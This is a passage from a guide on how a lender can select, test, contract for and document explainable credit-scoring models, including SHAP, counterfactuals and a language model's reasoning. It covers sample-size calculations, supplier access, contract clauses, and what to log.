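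| Applicant | "With €12,000 less debt, we would have approved this application." | The model approves the application with that change |
| Loan officer | "These reasons will help you spot mistakes." | Officers catch more wrong recommendations with the reasons than without them |
| Developer | "No input gives away the outcome." | Attributions to find suspicious fields, then a check of when staff fill them in |
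| Auditor | "The neighbourhood does not change decisions." | Decisions on pairs of files that differ only in the neighbourhood |

Under the first claim, the lender still has to decide what value replaces the missed payments and which other fields change with them. If it sets missed payments to zero but keeps a loan grade that already reflects them, a correct reason may look wrong. It could recalculate the grade as well, or treat missed payments and loan grade as a single reason called "payment history".

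### What the supplier lets the lender see

The lender can run its own scorecard and boosted trees as often as it likes, but it needs the supplier's help with a bought-in model. Cutter Consortium's *Explain Yourself* points out that under both the GDPR and the AI Act, the organisation using a model to make a decision owes the explanation even if it did not develop the model. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* says that this organisation often lacks the necessary evidence. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result.

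The lender should therefore ask each supplier for five things before testing starts:

| Access | What the lender cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Permission to run altered applications | Test whether the stated reasons affect the decision |
| A fixed model version | Apply its test results to later decisions, or rerun a contested one |
| Probabilities for "approve" and "deny" | Measure small effects without a great many runs |
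| The reasoning text in the form it will store | Test the text that it will later rely on |
| Model weights | Examine the model's internal activity |

Testing can take far fewer runs when the supplier returns the model's output probabilities. Suppose that removing a letter lowers the chance of refusal from 62% to 58%. If model C answers without reasoning first and the supplier returns probabilities, the lender can see this drop in two runs, one with the letter and one without. If the supplier returns only the words, the lender needs about 1,200 runs of each version to bring the standard error of the difference down to two percentage points.

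A fixed version matters most, because a supplier can replace a hosted model without telling its customers, and the lender's test results would then no longer apply to the model it uses. Piernot warns that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. The lender can check for this by rerunning the same 100 files every week. If the scoring service always gives the same file the same score, any change in a score means the model has been updated. If an update changes the scores of 3% of files like these, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 scores will change. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so the lender would have to run each file several times and compare refusal rates.

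### Contract clauses

Several organisations have published contract clauses on explanations, mostly for public buyers. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document with no official status, include an optional Article 14 on individual decisions. This article requires the supplier to provide the information needed to explain how the system produced a particular output and to let the people affected verify this. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk.

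The Commission's clauses also require the supplier to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. But they leave Annex E, which should list the measures that make the system transparent, for the buyer to complete. The supplier must reassess the system after a "substantial modification", which the clauses define as an unplanned change that affects compliance with them or alters the system's purpose. If the buyer has set no standard for explanations in Annex E, an update that makes explanations worse may not count as a substantial modification. A lender using these clauses should therefore copy its own tests and pass marks into the annex.

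The Society for Computers & Law, a British association, has written clauses for commercial contracts. At the customer's request, the supplier must explain the logic behind an individual output and "which features contributed most", in line with "Good Industry Practice". In *More model contractual AI clauses*, Sanchez-Graells objects that the clause does not specify how the supplier must produce the explanation or whether a post-hoc one is acceptable. The parties must also define good practice themselves, and suppliers usually have more bargaining power. A supplier could comply by sending either SHAP or LIME values, although the two may give quite different reasons.

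A March draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, deals more directly with changes to a model. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. It also let the government run its own automated tests on the live system at any time. In June, GSA revised the draft so that contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

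GSA issued the final clause ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), with an effective date of 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The clause combines notice of model changes, access to the new version and testing by the buyer. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy this structure. A lender can support most of the claims listed above by running its own tests, even without the model's weights.

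The March draft also required the system to summarise its intermediate steps, state which model handled each request and cite its sources. The model's name is useful evidence of which version was used. The summary needs the same tests as any other self-explanation.

Canada has the strictest rule on keeping old versions. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments that use proprietary software for automated decisions must obtain and safeguard every released version of it. The government also keeps the right to access and test the system. Few suppliers of hosted language models would hand over every version to a private lender. A lender could more realistically demand continued access to the version it used until applicants can no longer contest the resulting decisions.

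### Choosing a method, and the AI Act scores

Once access is settled, the lender can choose a method for each claim. The scorecard needs only its table of points. For the boosted trees, SHAP can suggest likely reasons and a search can find counterfactuals, but the lender should confirm both by rerunning the application. For the language model, the lender can take reasons from the model's own explanation and test them by altering the file.

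In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They then combined the scores according to which properties, in their reading, each part of the EU AI Act requires. The table shows four of the methods, including DiCE, which generates counterfactuals. The last column applies the study's formula to Article 86, which gives affected people the right to an explanation.

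| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Brevity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

"No false positives" means that the explanation names only inputs that influenced the output. SHAP scores 5 on this and LIME scores 2. Sovrano and colleagues got first estimates of the scores from ChatGPT, then reviewed them against the research literature and changed every one. They did not run the methods on a credit model. They say that the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study, and that the totals can help in choosing a method but do not prove compliance.

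The formula gives another reason for caution. It averages the scores within three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), then averages the groups. For SHAP under Article 86, with resistance to manipulation at half weight, this gives

- faithfulness: (5 + 5) / 10 = 1.0
- robustness: (4 + ½ × 4) / 7.5 = 0.8
- complexity: 3 / 5 = 0.6

and a total of 0.80. With an average, a strength in one group can make up for a failure in another. Anchors comes second although it has the lowest possible score for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues themselves classify as mandatory under Article 86. An applicant whose reasons change from one run to the next gains nothing from their being short.

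They varied the weights they had given the legal requirements, and the ranking did not change. They did not vary the scores, which are more doubtful than the weights. Raising one method's brevity score by one point adds about 0.07 to its total, far more than the gap between second and third place.

SHAP's high scores also depend on conditions that a lender may not meet. The 5 is for exact values, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that approximations can be less faithful. The 4 for stability is hard to reconcile with what Hwang and colleagues found on one set of loan records, where the leading reason often changed between runs. The scoring study also leaves out interpretable models that make the decisions themselves, so a lender cannot use it to judge whether model A would be better than model B with SHAP.

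### Pass marks and the number of cases

The lender should write down its tests and pass marks before anyone sees a result. SHAP and LIME each did better on some of the tests described earlier, so a team that chose its test after seeing the results could justify either method.

Suppose the lender tests the claim about main reasons on 300 refused applications drawn at random. For models A and B, it replaces the value of the named main reason with the typical value among approved applicants, and the case fails if the predicted risk falls by less than five points. Model C returns only a decision, so the lender runs each file 20 times with the evidence for the named reason and 20 times without it. The case fails if removing the evidence reduces the number of refusals by fewer than five. A model passes only if no case fails.

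If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 random cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

So if the lender finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. With one failure, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the lender would need roughly 473 cases to keep it below 1%.

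The calculation applies only to the kind of applications the lender sampled and the model version it tested. It is also much less precise for small groups. If 30 of the 300 applicants are self-employed and none of their cases fails, the failure rate for self-employed applicants could still be as high as 9.5%. To make the same claim about them, the lender needs to test 300 of their files.

A strict pass mark will sometimes reject a good explanation tool. One that fails in only 0.2% of cases has about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 cases. Where the lender can tolerate more errors, it can allow some failures. Suppose it wants a stability test to show that the main reason changes in fewer than 5% of cases when it repeats the run and rounds the applicant's income to the nearest €100. Up to eight changes in 300 cases would support that claim with the same confidence.

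### Results for the three candidates

The following results are invented, but they resemble findings from earlier sections:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| Main reason fails the change test, out of 300 | 0 | 11 | 57 |
| Main reason is unstable, out of 300 | 1 | 4 | 42 |

Model A passes both tests. Its one unstable case is an applicant with two nearly equal reasons, and the letter could give both.

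Model B passes the stability test but fails the change test when SHAP chooses the reasons. The lender can keep the model and fix this by changing each input in turn and citing only those whose change lowers the risk by at least five points. Since rerunning boosted trees takes almost no compute, the lender can do this for every letter and no longer has to infer the failure rate from a sample. Some applicants will have no single input that passes, for example because several records show the same problem. Staff can handle those letters, perhaps by grouping the related inputs. The lender should test the new process on a fresh set of refusals, because it used the first set to find the fault.

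Model C fails both tests by a wide margin. Some of its 57 failures may be due to chance, since 20 runs give only a rough estimate of the refusal rate, but chance is unlikely to explain most of them. The test already took 12,000 runs. Checking every refusal letter the same way would take 40 runs per letter, and the lender would still need a plan for the letters that failed.

### Testing with loan officers

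Before using the reasons, the lender should test whether the reasons help its loan officers. It can prepare files in which it knows the recommendation is wrong, for instance by giving the model an income that differs from the payslip. Some officers see the recommendation and the risk estimate, while others also see the reasons. The lender then counts how many wrong recommendations each group overrides and how many right ones each group follows. It needs both figures because an officer who overrode every recommendation would catch every mistake but also reject every correct recommendation.

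This test takes more effort than the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% in the share of mistakes caught, the lender needs about 385 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group. With 20 officers, each needs to review about 20 wrong files for each version of the test. If only one file in four is wrong, so that officers do not come to expect errors, each officer reviews 80 files per version, or 320 to compare all three models' reasons with no reasons. At five minutes per file, this takes each officer nearly 27 hours. Leaving out model C, which has already failed, reduces the time to 20 hours.

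Suppose the officers catch 40% of wrong recommendations without reasons, 51% with model A's points and 47% with model B's reasons, and follow right recommendations equally often in all three cases. The improvement with model A is fairly clear. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement with model B runs from about 0 to 14 percentage points, and the uncertainty is larger than that because each officer made many of the decisions. The lender can record that model B's reasons did not appear to make officers worse at catching mistakes, but it has only weak evidence that they helped.

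### Accuracy and cost

The lender should compare accuracy and cost only among candidates that have passed. Averaging everything into one total would let model C's accuracy make up for reasons that are often wrong, much as brevity made up for instability in the AI Act scores.

Suppose that, at the same approval rate, model B would prevent 60 more defaults a year than model A, and each default costs €4,000. Model B would then save €240,000 a year, so it would be worth choosing if the extra checking, documentation and audits cost €90,000. But if a generalised additive model prevented 40 of those 60 defaults, model B would save only €80,000 more than the additive model. That is less than the €90,000 in extra costs, so the lender would do better with the additive model.

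The ICO describes another option, common in banking and insurance. Some firms use an interpretable model for decisions about customers and an opaque "challenger" model to compare results or find useful inputs. The firm can then see what the interpretable model misses without having to explain the challenger to customers. The ICO advises firms to document such use. If the challenger's results reach the people who make decisions, the firm should explain the challenger to the same standard as the main model.

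Model C could still extract facts from letters for one of the other models to use. The lender would then have to test how often the extracted facts match the documents, which is much easier than finding out why the model refused someone.

### Wording the selection record

The selection record should name the version the lender chose, the candidates it rejected, the pass marks with the date it set them, all the results including failures, and the person responsible for checking the explanations. It should also describe the evidence in terms that the tests can support. The figures in these examples are invented:

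| Evidence | Overclaiming | Supportable |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP report | "The model bases refusals on payment history and does not discriminate by sex." | "In 300 random refusals by version 2.1, payment history had the largest average SHAP value, measured against 500 approved applicants. We tested for sex discrimination separately." |
| Counterfactual letter | "Your debt caused the refusal. Repay €12,000 and we will approve your loan." | "We would have approved this application with €12,000 less debt and no other changes. Other changes might also have been enough. We will assess any new application afresh." |
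| Stored chain of thought | "The log shows why the model refused the loan." | "The log contains the text the model wrote before refusing. It mentions the overdraft. Without the overdraft, refusals fell from 19 to 6 in 20 runs." |
| Activation-based finding | "The model does not consider ethnicity." | "Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned ethnicity in 4 of 200 files that did not state it. Changing the applicants' names changed 3 of the 200 decisions." |

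The SHAP sentence names the reference group because a different group could have ranked another input first. The lender does not promise a loan in the counterfactual letter because its model, its cut-off or the applicant's circumstances may have changed by the time the applicant applies again. The sentence about the chain of thought can give the overdraft as a reason only because staff removed the overdraft from the file and ran the file again. The activation finding does not show that the model ignored ethnicity in the other 196 files, so the lender reports the effect of changing the names in all 200.

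### What to log and when to test again

For each decision, the lender should keep:

- the application as the model received it, including any retrieved documents
- the model version, prompt, settings and cut-off
- the output, any reasoning text, and any processing that followed
- the explanation it sent, with the method and reference data behind it
- what the loan officer decided, and whether they overrode the model

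It should repeat the relevant tests when:

- the supplier announces a new version, or the weekly files reveal one
- the lender retrains the model or changes the prompt, the cut-off or the list of reasons
- the mix of applicants shifts, for example after the lender enters a new market
- a contested case shows that a letter gave a false reason
- a year has passed since the last full test

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, gives an example of why accuracy alone is a poor trigger. A fraud-detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day stayed 98.46% accurate for a year, but by the time auditors arrived, explanations fell below the required quality for 23% of its decisions overall and 62% in the highest-risk group. Tracking explanation quality separately for each risk group is a sensible precaution, but the figures need care. Pathak's quality score combines how much of the prediction the top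 inputs cover, whether SHAP and LIME agree, and whether explanations stay similar over time, and none of these tests faithfulness directly. The reported growth in poor explanations, 0.8 percentage points a week, would add about 42 points in a year, which does not fit a final figure of 23%.

### Claims that need other evidence

Some of the most important claims in a selection record should not rest on explanations. To test whether neighbourhood affects decisions, the lender should compare matched files, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and also compare approvals and repayments by group. To test a 60% risk estimate, it should check how many borrowers with similar estimates defaulted. To check the accuracy of its records, staff can compare 300 random files with the original documents. If they find no serious errors, the rate of such errors is probably below about 1%, by the same calculation as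 before.

Checking whether a particular refusal was right requires an appeal process. The person who hears the appeal should have the authority to reverse the decision and access to the original documents. They should also form their own view before reading the model's reasons, which might otherwise persuade them. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), has sections on human intervention and contesting decisions, and it also applies to tools bought from vendors. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

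The lender cannot work out its error rate from appeals alone. Suppose it refuses 5,000 people, 40 of them appeal, and it reverses 12 decisions. The 30% reversal rate among appeals is not its error rate, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. Dividing the 12 reversals by all 5,000 refusals gives 0.24%, but this leaves out the many wrongly refused applicants who never appeal. To estimate how often it would reverse its own refusals, the lender has to put a random sample of all refusals through the same review, whether or not the applicant appealed.
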